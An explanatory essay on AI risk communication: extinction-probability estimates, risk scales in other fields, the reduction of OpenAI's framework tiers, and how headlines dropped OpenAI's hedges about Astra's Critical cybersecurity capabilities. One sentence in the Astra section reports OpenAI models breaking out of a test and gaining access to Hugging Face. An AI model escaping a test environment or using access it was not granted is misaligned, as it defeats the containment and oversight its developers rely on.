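"The end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike, but the periods end almost six years apart. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. It would be lower if most of the danger came from more powerful systems built later. In either case, Chen's headline more than doubles the risk that Hubinger's figure implies for that date. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* reported the estimate more carefully, keeping Hubinger's period and noting that the estimate was personal.

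Comparisons with other well-known estimates had the same weakness. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's 10% beside 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's estimate was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Axios described Hinton's as the chance of extinction, but Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe.

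### Deep uncertainty or an intolerable risk?

Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Axios suggested that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while people outside increasingly heard it as a safety alarm.

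If Axios is right about the shorthand, many people misunderstood what kind of number it was. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone could check Graunt's sums, but extinction has no such records and no agreed reference class, since it could count as a new technology going wrong, the loss of a species, or something with no precedent. An estimate of extinction risk therefore describes the speaker's state of mind, but a television viewer will naturally take it as a measured likelihood.

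*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that experts' estimates of P(doom), the field's half-joking name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, also range from effectively zero to 99%. Estimates that vary this much are clearly not measurements.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) shows how a single probability can hide how much evidence is behind it. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But any of the three faces you haven't seen could also have a star, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six.

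Lohn applies this to AI by splitting an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance would give a probability of 25%. So would an expert with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because a quarter of the little evidence they have points to catastrophe. The first expert has strong grounds for thinking that catastrophe probably won't happen, while the second knows almost nothing about whether it will.

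The public still has good reason to be alarmed if the second expert's 10% means "we don't know whether this will kill everyone". On Lohn's own measure, a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible to someone with so little evidence against it.

Axios also explained why people might refuse such a risk even if they understood it. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, with no known way to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

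A 10% chance of extinction over ten years gives every person alive about a 1% risk of death each year, around a hundred times the level the UK nuclear industry calls unacceptable for the public. Even if Hubinger overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the risk would still be at the edge of what the UK tolerates from a nuclear plant. Saeri and colleagues similarly write of their own results that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks.

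The comparison with reactors is imperfect. Engineers can test reactor parts and count failures, so regulators have some way to check whether a plant meets their limit. How much risk people should accept also depends on what they get in return. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separately examines what chance of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth.

The post's 100 million views probably also had causes other than people comparing 10% with aviation standards. Lichtenberg points out that the post appeared when most Americans already opposed new data centres. He also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

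Even so, the case for alarm is stronger than the case that the public simply misunderstood. People may well have been wrong about where the number came from, but it would have to be enormously imprecise for the risk to be acceptable. Their more serious mistake would be to apply it to current models. Hubinger was talking about the next decade and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have an alignment plan for it. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in its existing models "low". That rating is compatible with Hubinger's statement, which was about systems that companies may build next.

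## How many levels a scale should have

A tier name gives readers less information than a percentage does. Tiers form an ordinal scale, which puts levels in order without showing how far apart they are. Someone who learns that a model has moved up a tier knows that it is more capable, but not whether the danger has grown by a tenth or a hundredfold. The name alone also doesn't show what anyone should do.

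People who warn the public about avalanches, terrorism, asteroids and epidemics have faced both problems for years. Some redesigned their scales, usually by cutting or rewording levels, though the World Health Organization added a level. There is very little evidence that the public understood the new versions better.

### The distance between avalanche levels

European avalanche services rate each region's danger as low, moderate, considerable, high or very high. The rating depends on how unstable the snow is, how widespread the unstable spots are, and how large an avalanche would be. Scientists think the danger rises exponentially from level to level, but they disagree about how much each step multiplies it. Studies based on accidents estimate a factor of two to four, while a simplified calculation gave about ten.

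Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, tested whether people in Scotland read the scale this way. In spring 2021, they asked 320 users of the Scottish forecasts to imagine someone crossing a large, steep snow slope. For each level, the users estimated the chance that this person would trigger an avalanche, using a slider from 0 to 100. Nineteen of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters answered the same question.

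| Level | Users' average | Compared with level below | Forecasters' average | Compared with level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.7% | | 3.0% | |
| Moderate | 23.9% | 2.8 times | 17.3% | 5.8 times |
| Considerable | 46.1% | 1.9 times | 41.5% | 2.4 times |
| High | 65.9% | 1.4 times | 63.8% | 1.5 times |
| Very high | 83.9% | 1.3 times | 81.8% | 1.3 times |

The users' averages rise by 15 to 22 points at each step, almost in a straight line. If people had read the scale as exponential, each average would have been the same multiple of the one before, but that multiple shrinks for both groups.

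Ebert and colleagues also checked each person's answers against a looser standard, which required only that each increase be bigger than the one before. Someone who answered 5% for "low" and 10% for "moderate" would need to answer more than 15% for "considerable". Only 10.6% of users and about one in five forecasters met this standard. Even when the researchers left out the top level, which Scotland never uses, only 25% of users and 37% of forecasters met it.

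The slider was part of the problem because it accepted only whole numbers. A person who thought that each step quadrupled the chance would have had to start below 0.4% to avoid passing 100% at the top, and the slider did not allow that. But answers of 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 50% would have met the looser standard, so the slider does not explain why nine in ten users failed it.

A likelier cause is that people greatly overestimated the danger at the lower levels. One published estimate is that a skier who takes no precautions has at most a 1% chance of triggering an avalanche on a fresh slope at the "considerable" level. Users put the chance at 46%. An estimate that starts at 46% can only slightly more than double over the next two levels before it reaches 100%. People may also have spread the five levels across the slider because it ran from 0 to 100.

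Misjudging the steps could be dangerous. Swiss data on accidents and skiers' movements suggest that the risk to a skier rises about fourfold from "low" to "moderate" and fourfold again from "moderate" to "considerable", or sixteenfold in all. The users' averages imply a rise of about fivefold and the forecasters' about fourteenfold, so the forecasters were much closer at the lower end of the scale, where most decisions about going out are presumably made. Roughly 50–80% of deaths, depending on the activity, occur under a "considerable" rating, although services issue it less than 30% of the time and its place in the middle of the scale makes such days look average.

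Printing the true probabilities might make matters worse. At the "high" level, the chance of triggering an avalanche on a particular slope may be only 10–20%, which would ordinarily be called "unlikely", but the official description of that level uses "likely". Ten of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%, perhaps because they knew how rare avalanches are on any one slope. Ebert and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to call the danger "unlikely", and worry that people who saw realistic numbers would ignore them.

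One suggestion is to compare risks instead, for example by telling skiers that an avalanche is up to ten times as likely today as yesterday. This would show how far apart the levels are without making anyone interpret a small absolute number. Another suggestion is to divide each level into three, as the Swiss service does, so that people can see where on the curve they are. That works only if forecasters can assign the sublevels consistently. The study did not test either idea.

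### A terrorism alert that stayed on yellow

In 2002 the US government introduced a terrorism alert with five levels of risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). It didn't state how much the risk rose from one colour to the next, but critics complained more about the lack of instructions. Schneier's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* contrasted the colours with DEFCON, the US military's five alert levels, where each change requires units to carry out specific procedures. When the colour changed, the public had no comparable procedures to follow, only advice to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape.

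The colour also seldom changed. In September 2009, the national level was yellow and the level for aviation was orange. An archived Department of Homeland Security page shows the same levels in November 2010. The national level never fell to blue or green, so only three of the five levels were used in practice.

A task force reviewed the system in 2009 and found that the public was at best indifferent to it and at worst lacked confidence in it. The task force recommended cutting the scale to three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one, but its members could not agree whether to keep the colours, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* argued for only two levels, because Americans were used to two-level weather warnings.

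The task force also wanted officials to lower a raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. "The escalators need to run both ways," it wrote, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. The 15-day limit would probably have done more than removing levels. An official who lowers the alert a week before an attack can expect blame, but faces little consequence for leaving it too high. A three-level scale would stay too high for the same reason. AI developers face a similar imbalance when they apply a tier as a precaution. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4, but set no deadline.

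In April 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert: "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that was also specific and about to happen. Each alert had an expiry date, and on an ordinary day there was no alert. The department issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general threats that did not justify an alert.

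The reform removed three levels and later put one back at the bottom, presumably because officials wanted to warn people about threats that fell short of a specific plot. The new system ended the government's permanent warning. But there is no good evidence that people understood it better, and the government issued no alerts in its first four years, so people had none to interpret.

### New words for the same asteroid numbers

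Astronomers changed the wording of the Torino scale but kept all its levels. The scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, rates asteroids and comets from 0 to 10 by how likely they are to hit Earth and how much damage they would do. It originally described objects at levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) reported that even this wording alarmed the public more than astronomers expected. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, said that frightening people was "the opposite of what was intended".

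The 2005 revision relabelled levels 2 to 4 as "meriting attention by astronomers", but Binzel told MIT News that the calculations behind the levels were "still exactly the same". The new wording made clear whose job it was to respond, which the terrorism colours had never done, and what would probably happen next. For example, in the current text for level 1, The Planetary Society's *The Torino Scale* says new observations "very likely" will move the object to level 0.

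That forecast matters because the scale previously led to embarrassing reversals. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* describes the public seeing NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. NASA scientist Donald Yeomans compared a newly found asteroid to a hurricane far out in the Atlantic. At first "you can't rule out that it will hit Miami", but with more data forecasters can rule out one city after another.

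The estimated chance of an impact can also rise before it drops to zero. Suppose astronomers know that an asteroid will cross Earth's orbit somewhere along a stretch 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth inside it and every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations then shorten the stretch to 33 Earth-widths. If Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. The next observations will probably shorten the stretch again and leave Earth outside it, and the chance will then be zero.

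The asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. Astronomers found it in December 2024, and by late January 2025 they put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at just over 1%. It was big enough to devastate a city, so they rated it level 3. The estimate roughly tripled, peaking at 3.1% on 18 February, but the level stayed at 3. Within a week the estimate fell to a few thousandths of one per cent, and the asteroid dropped to level 0. Under the revised wording, the public was right to pay attention, since the chance was above 1% and the possible impact was less than ten years away.

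Astronomers published a numerical probability alongside the level throughout, so readers could follow its rise and fall. But the episode can't show whether the new wording worked better, because nobody knows how the same readers would have reacted to "meriting concern". *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reports that critics thought asteroid risks too remote, complex and variable for simple numbers and colours, and the revision did not address that objection.

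AI developers could copy the practice of saying how a rating will probably change, but they usually couldn't copy the reassuring forecast. An asteroid's path is fixed, and a few more nights of observation normally settle whether it will hit Earth. Laboratory trials of an AI model are too slow to settle its rating that quickly, and successive models are more likely to move up a tier than down.

### An emergency declaration with nothing below it

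The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem, because its alarm had only one level. Under rules its member states adopted in 2005, its director-general could either declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern" or not. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. On 11 March, the director-general called it a pandemic, which sounded like a higher level of alarm, but the rules had no such level.

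A committee that reviewed the rules considered adding a level below a full emergency declaration. *IHR Review Committee on the Functioning of the IHR* (Wieler, 2021) gives arguments for and against it. The new level could let countries prepare in stages, in proportion to the risk. Countries might also report outbreaks sooner if they did not risk the travel restrictions that can follow a full declaration.

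The objections were largely practical. Nobody had worked out the criteria for the new level, or how WHO's response to it would differ from the advice in its ordinary outbreak notices. Wieler's presentation described the level as "not useful if purpose only to alert people". An intermediate level could also mislead people about an outbreak that was confined to one region but already needed the world's attention.

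Negotiators nevertheless proposed an "early action alert" for events below the emergency threshold, as Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* reported. Member states rejected it and added a level at the top instead. Since September 2025, the director-general has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency" for a communicable disease that requires rapid international action. The disease must also be, or be at high risk of, spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption.

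WHO soon used the new level to say that an outbreak fell short of it. In May 2026, WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency, and added in the same sentence that it "does not meet the criteria of pandemic emergency" (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*). WHO's expert committee then rated the risk "high" in the affected countries and their region but "low" globally. Both statements correct the misreading of "emergency of international concern" as a danger to the whole world. In August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reached the same two conclusions.

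But adding a top level also made the old one look less serious, although its definition had not changed. In May, Health Policy Watch called the Ebola declaration WHO's "second-highest level of alert". In October, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) described WHO's 2022 and 2024 mpox declarations as "its highest alarm level". Each description was correct for the date of the declaration. Someone who read both articles could still conclude that WHO had been more worried about mpox than about Ebola, when it had made the same declaration about each. Comparing old and new AI ratings can mislead in the same way when a developer changes its scale but keeps a level's name.

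The lack of a lower level still troubles some people. Helen Clark, who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, said in October that once WHO declares an emergency, "we're already acting too late for so many people". Mpox cases were rising and a new variant was spreading in 2023, but WHO didn't declare its second mpox emergency until August 2024. Els Torreele, who wrote the panel's report on mpox, said "a lot of alarm bells were ringing, but nobody was really listening". An intermediate alert might have been ignored too. Clark and Torreele asked for investment in local health care and research, which is closer to the review committee's view that an alert needs to come with a response.

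No published test shows whether the public understands two levels better than one. The Ebola announcements gave people more information than a declaration alone would have, but much of the extra information came from the separate regional and global ratings.

### What OpenAI removed in 2025

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company cut these to "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". The reasoning resembles the complaint about the terrorism colours, that a level is of little use if nobody has to do anything when a model reaches it. (Anthropic later removed levels as well, but from the top of its scale.)

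Medium had also begun to lose its value for telling models apart. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary critical of OpenAI's decision to drop the Low and Medium levels, concedes that every decent model would by then have been at least Medium. But it argues that the two levels had helped people compare models on a scale from no danger at all to too dangerous to train further.

Medium did have one practical function, as the limit for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The old framework graded risk both before and after safeguards, and the limit applied to the grade after safeguards. A model could therefore be High without safeguards and Medium with them, and outsiders could see both grades. The two remaining tiers grade only capability.

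| What outsiders could learn | Four-level framework | Two-level framework |
|---|---|---|
| Ability short of High | Low or Medium | Only that it is below High |
| Risk after safeguards | A grade from Low to Critical | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it |
| Ability to persuade people | A grade | No grade; OpenAI handles it under other policies |

OpenAI's old scale used the same four words for a model with and without its safeguards, which made it easy to confuse capability with residual risk. The new arrangement avoids that confusion because "High" can refer only to capability. But OpenAI did this by dropping the public grade for residual risk, when it could have kept the grade under a different name.

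The last row of the table involves a decision about topics as well as levels. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion when OpenAI stopped testing for it specifically. OpenAI now relies on measures such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. These measures may work well, but they don't show outsiders whether the next model is more persuasive than the last.

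Below High, readers can no longer see a model approaching the threshold. In OpenAI's 2024 scorecards, the grade for biological threats was Low for GPT-4o and Medium for o1, a later model. Under the present scale, both would simply be below High. An invented series of four models shows what can disappear. Suppose that the developer applies the High tier once it thinks a model is at least 5% likely to have the dangerous ability:

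| Model | Chance that it has the ability | Increase | Two-level scale | With a Medium level from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | | Below High | Low |
| Second | 1% | 5 times | Below High | Medium |
| Third | 4% | 4 times | Below High | Medium |
| Fourth | 6% | 1.5 times | High | High |

The two biggest increases leave the two-level rating unchanged, while the smallest leads to an announcement and probably headlines. A reader who sees only the ratings will think the fourth model was a sudden leap. Restoring Medium would reveal the first increase but still hide the second. OpenAI partly filled this gap when it described models before ChatGPT Agent as "on the cusp" of High, a phrase that worked as an unofficial third level but had no definition.

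The distance between High and Critical is large and varies by subject. In biology, OpenAI writes that the new kinds of threat at Critical could kill millions of people, whereas its definition of severe harm starts at thousands. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

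The High threshold for cybersecurity covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The Critical threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the first threshold vague and the second "extremely high". It adds that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work, which a definition based on automation might miss.

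If readers treat these tiers as Scottish skiers treated avalanche levels, they will underestimate the difference between High and Critical. They may also assume that two High models are about equally dangerous, even if one has barely crossed the High threshold and the other has almost reached Critical.

Two levels are enough for a company that has two sets of safeguards, but outsiders who want to know how quickly models are becoming more dangerous need to see smaller changes. Adding levels might not help them, since many people read five side-effect categories as two. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a better precedent than OpenAI's old Medium level because they give early warning and are tied to a response. The WHO committee found that the proposed intermediate alert lacked such a response.

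## How news reports change a graded claim

Most people learn about an AI model's risk tier from a news report, and a headline has room for perhaps ten words. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did have them. Between those dates, anyone who wrote that Astra had reached the Critical tier was claiming more than OpenAI had. Many journalists retold the same short text within a few days, so their coverage is a rough natural experiment in how news reports change a hedged claim.

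### What OpenAI announced

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) in many critical systems. The other is to devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

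OpenAI's wording grew firmer over four posts. The last, *Safety overview* (2026), accompanied the model's release as GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | OpenAI on whether Astra was Critical | What OpenAI was holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls |
| 18 August | "may meet" | Its largest planned training run and "a significant number" of other workloads |
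| 1 September | "now believe Astra meets" | Some smaller experimental training runs |
| 3 September | "meets" | Access to the most advanced cyber abilities, except for a small group of testers |

The change from "may" to "meets" reflected new evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI had only preliminary results from the previous few days. By September, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that V8's maintainers did not know about. With experts directing it, Astra also broke into a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. These results demonstrated an ability that the August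 results had only failed to rule out. It still takes judgment to conclude from one browser and one operating system that Astra could break into "many" critical systems, which may be why OpenAI wrote "believe".

The pauses had two causes, which news reports could easily treat as one. In July, other OpenAI models broke out of a test and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. Separately, the Astra results led it to pause any Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

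OpenAI also dropped the hedge in places, including the title of its August post, which mentions "critical cyber capabilities." On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of Astra, "Given its cyber capabilities, we need a little longer to do this safely." That was accurate, since Astra was plainly better at hacking than earlier models. But anyone who had just read about "critical" capabilities could take his statement as confirmation that Astra had them.

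### Seventeen August headlines

The next table sorts 17 headlines from 7 to 11 August, 16 from news stories and one from a policy database. The sample is small and chosen by hand, and some of the headlines are from reprints of agency stories, so it can show which changes occur but not how common they are across all coverage.

| Question | What the headline did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Is Astra Critical? | Hedged ("may possess", "possible") | 2 |
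| | Treated it as a fact ("hits") | 3 |
| | Unclear ("critical cybersecurity risk concerns") | 1 |
| | Did not mention the tier | 11 |
| Ability or risk? | Ability, or the threshold for it | 4 |
| | Risk | 6 |
| | "Concerns" or "worries" | 5 |
| | Neither | 2 |
| How much did OpenAI pause? | "Some" work or development | 3 |
| | A slowdown or delay | 4 |
| | A pause or halt with no limit stated | 6 |
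| | Did not mention a pause | 4 |

Most of the 17 headlines left out the tier, so they didn't need to hedge it. Of the six that mentioned it, two kept OpenAI's uncertainty. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) is the closest of the 17 to what OpenAI wrote. The other is Asharq Al-Awsat's headline for a Reuters story, *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026).

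iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) is the clearest example of a headline that drops a hedge. The summary on the same page reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold, so the headline writer probably had the right information and lost the hedge while shortening it. Europa Press' *OpenAI pausa las actividades internas de su modelo en desarrollo Astra* (2026) goes on to give the reason as "sus capacidades de ciberseguridad críticas", its critical cybersecurity capabilities. That headline omits both the hedge and the limits of the pause, since "las actividades internas" suggests that OpenAI had paused all of its internal work on Astra.

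"Hits" was not a good headline for 8 August, even though it turned out to be true when OpenAI later decided that Astra was Critical. If a developer announces ten times that it cannot rule out an ability, and the ability is 30% likely each time, an outlet that writes "hits" every time will be right about three times and wrong about seven.

The articles were much more careful than their headlines. At least 12 of the 17 items included OpenAI's "rule out" wording, either in the text or in the page summary. The page summary for Jackson Chen's Engadget article *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* (2026) wrongly attributes Astra to Meta, but still reports that the company couldn't "rule out critical cyber capabilities".

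A single story can also carry several headlines, some less precise than others. The Straits Times ran a Bloomberg story, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), under the on-page headline "OpenAI pauses some work on new Astra model on cyber concerns". The title that appears when someone shares the link omits "some". The description written for search engines is broader still, with OpenAI pausing "development of its new Astra AI model". People who see a story only in a feed or in search results may therefore get a less precise version than people who open it.

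### Capability becomes risk

*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (Paganini, 2026) both apply the tier's name to the risk, as the Reuters headline did. OpenAI did slow its work because of a risk, so "over cyber risk" would have been fair. But Critical is a grade of ability, and OpenAI had published no grade for the risk. Constantin's headline puts "critical" in quotation marks, which show that the word is someone else's term, but the share title for the same article, "OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk", omits them.

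SiliconANGLE's headline was accurate, but the article made this substitution lower down when it explained that a model "poses a Critical cybersecurity risk" if it can find certain flaws. The article also said OpenAI had not specified which of the two criteria "were met by Astra". This implies that Astra had met at least one, which OpenAI had not yet claimed.

Constantin also mistook High for the upper of OpenAI's two tiers, describing the company's models as having once neared "the top bar for biology".

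### How much OpenAI had paused

Three headlines showed that the pause was partial. They were Bloomberg's, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026, The Wall Street Journal), and *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026). The word "some" is short, so lack of space cannot fully explain why other headlines left it out.

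The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026) replaced the partial pause with a halt to a launch that had not begun, although the article accurately quotes OpenAI on pausing "internal activities". The headline of Kitson's *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (2026) is harder to classify because "projects" could mean some projects or all of them. The article's summary specifies "certain internal projects".

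Comparing these headlines only with OpenAI's post would overstate how many are distortions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report of the news, describes a delayed release, which the post does not mention. But a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release", and Altman's post also suggested a delay. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) used the word "delay" in its headline, while its text referred to "some portions" of the work and said that OpenAI would eventually release the model.

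OpenAI's post of 18 August then showed that the slowdown was larger than "pausing internal activities" had suggested, so "slows" was a good description, arguably better than the company's own. The word "halts" did not fit, because some training and testing of Astra continued throughout and OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first announcement.

### Coverage after the first week

Some later reports weakened OpenAI's hedge before the company had withdrawn it. On 18 August, Forlini (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company "had determined" that Astra "presented a 'Critical' cybersecurity risk". OpenAI had written that day that it had "determined that Astra models may have" a critical level of capability. Dropping "may" turned a possibility into a finding, and OpenAI made that omission more likely by writing "determined" about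 something it had not settled.

Forlini also paraphrased Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as treating it as a fact that Astra had "met the critical cybersecurity threshold". Those words are outside the quotation marks in Forlini's article, so either Forlini or Pachocki could have dropped the hedge. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) kept it, reporting that the company "couldn't rule out the possibility".

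After 1 September, a headline could accurately state the tier as a fact. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, used almost the same words as iClarified had in August, but this time the evidence supported them. Fortune (2026) was more careful, calling Astra the first model OpenAI "plans to release" that meets the threshold.

Reports still confused capability with risk after the uncertainty was resolved. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* described the tier correctly near the top. It then reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", and that this was the first time any model had "posed such a risk". OpenAI had in fact concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The article mentioned the safeguards, but it said that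 OpenAI considered the risk critical, when OpenAI considered it low enough for release. "Any model" is also too broad, because OpenAI grades only its own models and had called Astra the first that it was placing at this level.

Journalists sometimes added doubt as well. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained that Critical meant Astra "can potentially find and exploit" unknown flaws. OpenAI had written that Astra "can" do so "with the right tools and access". Axios may have meant "potentially" to cover that condition, but it sounds like doubt about whether Astra has the ability at all. OpenAI had also loosened the definition. Its framework requires success "without human intervention", while its September posts describe a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

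### Research on hedges in science news

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), the largest direct comparison, found that US news reports sounded less certain on average than paper abstracts describing the same scientific findings. This is the opposite of the common belief that journalists make uncertain findings sound certain, which the Astra headlines fit.

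The researchers first asked trained readers to rate about 1,550 findings on a six-point scale for how certain they sounded. They used these ratings to train a language model to predict the score of any sentence. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then looked for news sentences that restated a sentence from the paper being covered. Two sentences counted as a match if they shared at least three words, ignoring common ones such as "the", and if the shared words made up more than 30% of the different words in the pair. This produced 6,586 matches. In a hand check of 70 matches, 63 were about the same finding.

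Journalists still expressed less certainty than scientists after Pei and Jurgens controlled for the field, the journal, sentence length and several other differences. Much of the gap was in how they reported numbers. Journalists wrote "roughly" where scientists had given an exact figure, perhaps to make the article easier to read. They also expressed more uncertainty about the size and probability of effects.

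But journalists were more likely to discard hedges in which scientists express their own doubt, such as "we suspect that A affects B". Pei and Jurgens suggest that dropping these hedges makes a finding seem more objective. "We cannot rule out" is a hedge of this kind, because it describes what OpenAI knows. A news report can therefore be vaguer than its source overall and still omit the phrase that matters most for a tier.

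The matching method also limits the result. It finds only news sentences that stay fairly close to the original wording, and most pairs of articles yielded no match. A sentence that turned a cautious finding into "scientists discover cure" would have shared too few words with the abstract to be counted. The method also searched for sentences with verbs such as "find" or "conclude", which many headlines do not contain. Pei and Jurgens therefore give good evidence that reporters do not routinely strip hedges when they restate a finding in the body of an article, but much weaker evidence about headlines and free rewriting.

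They also found that counting hedging words is a poor way to measure certainty. The number of hedging words in a sentence correlated at only 0.55 with how certain it sounded to readers. A sentence that calls for more studies to find out whether one thing causes another, for instance, may have no hedging word in it but is plainly uncertain. In the Astra headlines, "flags", "concerns" and even quotation marks can also suggest doubt to some readers and not to others.

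### Exaggeration that begins in the press release

When a news story exaggerates a finding, the journalist is often repeating a press release. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared health news stories with the original papers and with 462 press releases from leading British universities. They checked, for example, whether a correlation in the paper had become a causal claim. A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

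These figures allow a rough estimate of where the exaggeration came from. If every press release led to the same number of stories, then out of 100 stories:

- 33 × 0.81, or about 27, exaggerated after an exaggerated release;
- 67 × 0.18, or about 12, exaggerated after an accurate one.

About 69% of the exaggerated stories would therefore have followed an exaggerated release. The exaggeration in the other 31% would have been introduced by the news outlet or at some other stage.

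In 2016, the Cardiff group added journal press releases and looked at caveats, or explicit warnings about what a study could not show. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were almost ten times as high when the press release had one. Press releases with caveats were no less likely to get coverage.

Correlations like these can mislead, because a tempting subject might lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The group therefore ran a randomised trial, which Rachel Adams and colleagues reported in 2019. Nine press offices supplied 312 press releases on health. The researchers edited a random selection of them to match the claims to the strength of the evidence, or to add a statement about whether the study could show cause.

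When the researchers compared the releases as originally assigned, the edits made little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories about releases assigned to the more accurate wording and in 52% of the others. One reason is that press officers and scientists could change the text again before sending it out, and some of the unedited releases were already accurate. When the researchers instead compared releases by the wording they were sent out with, the gap was wider, at 60% for accurate releases and 32% for the rest. This comparison tests the wording more directly, but it was not randomised, so the people who kept the cautious wording may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison showed that more accurate wording reduced news coverage.

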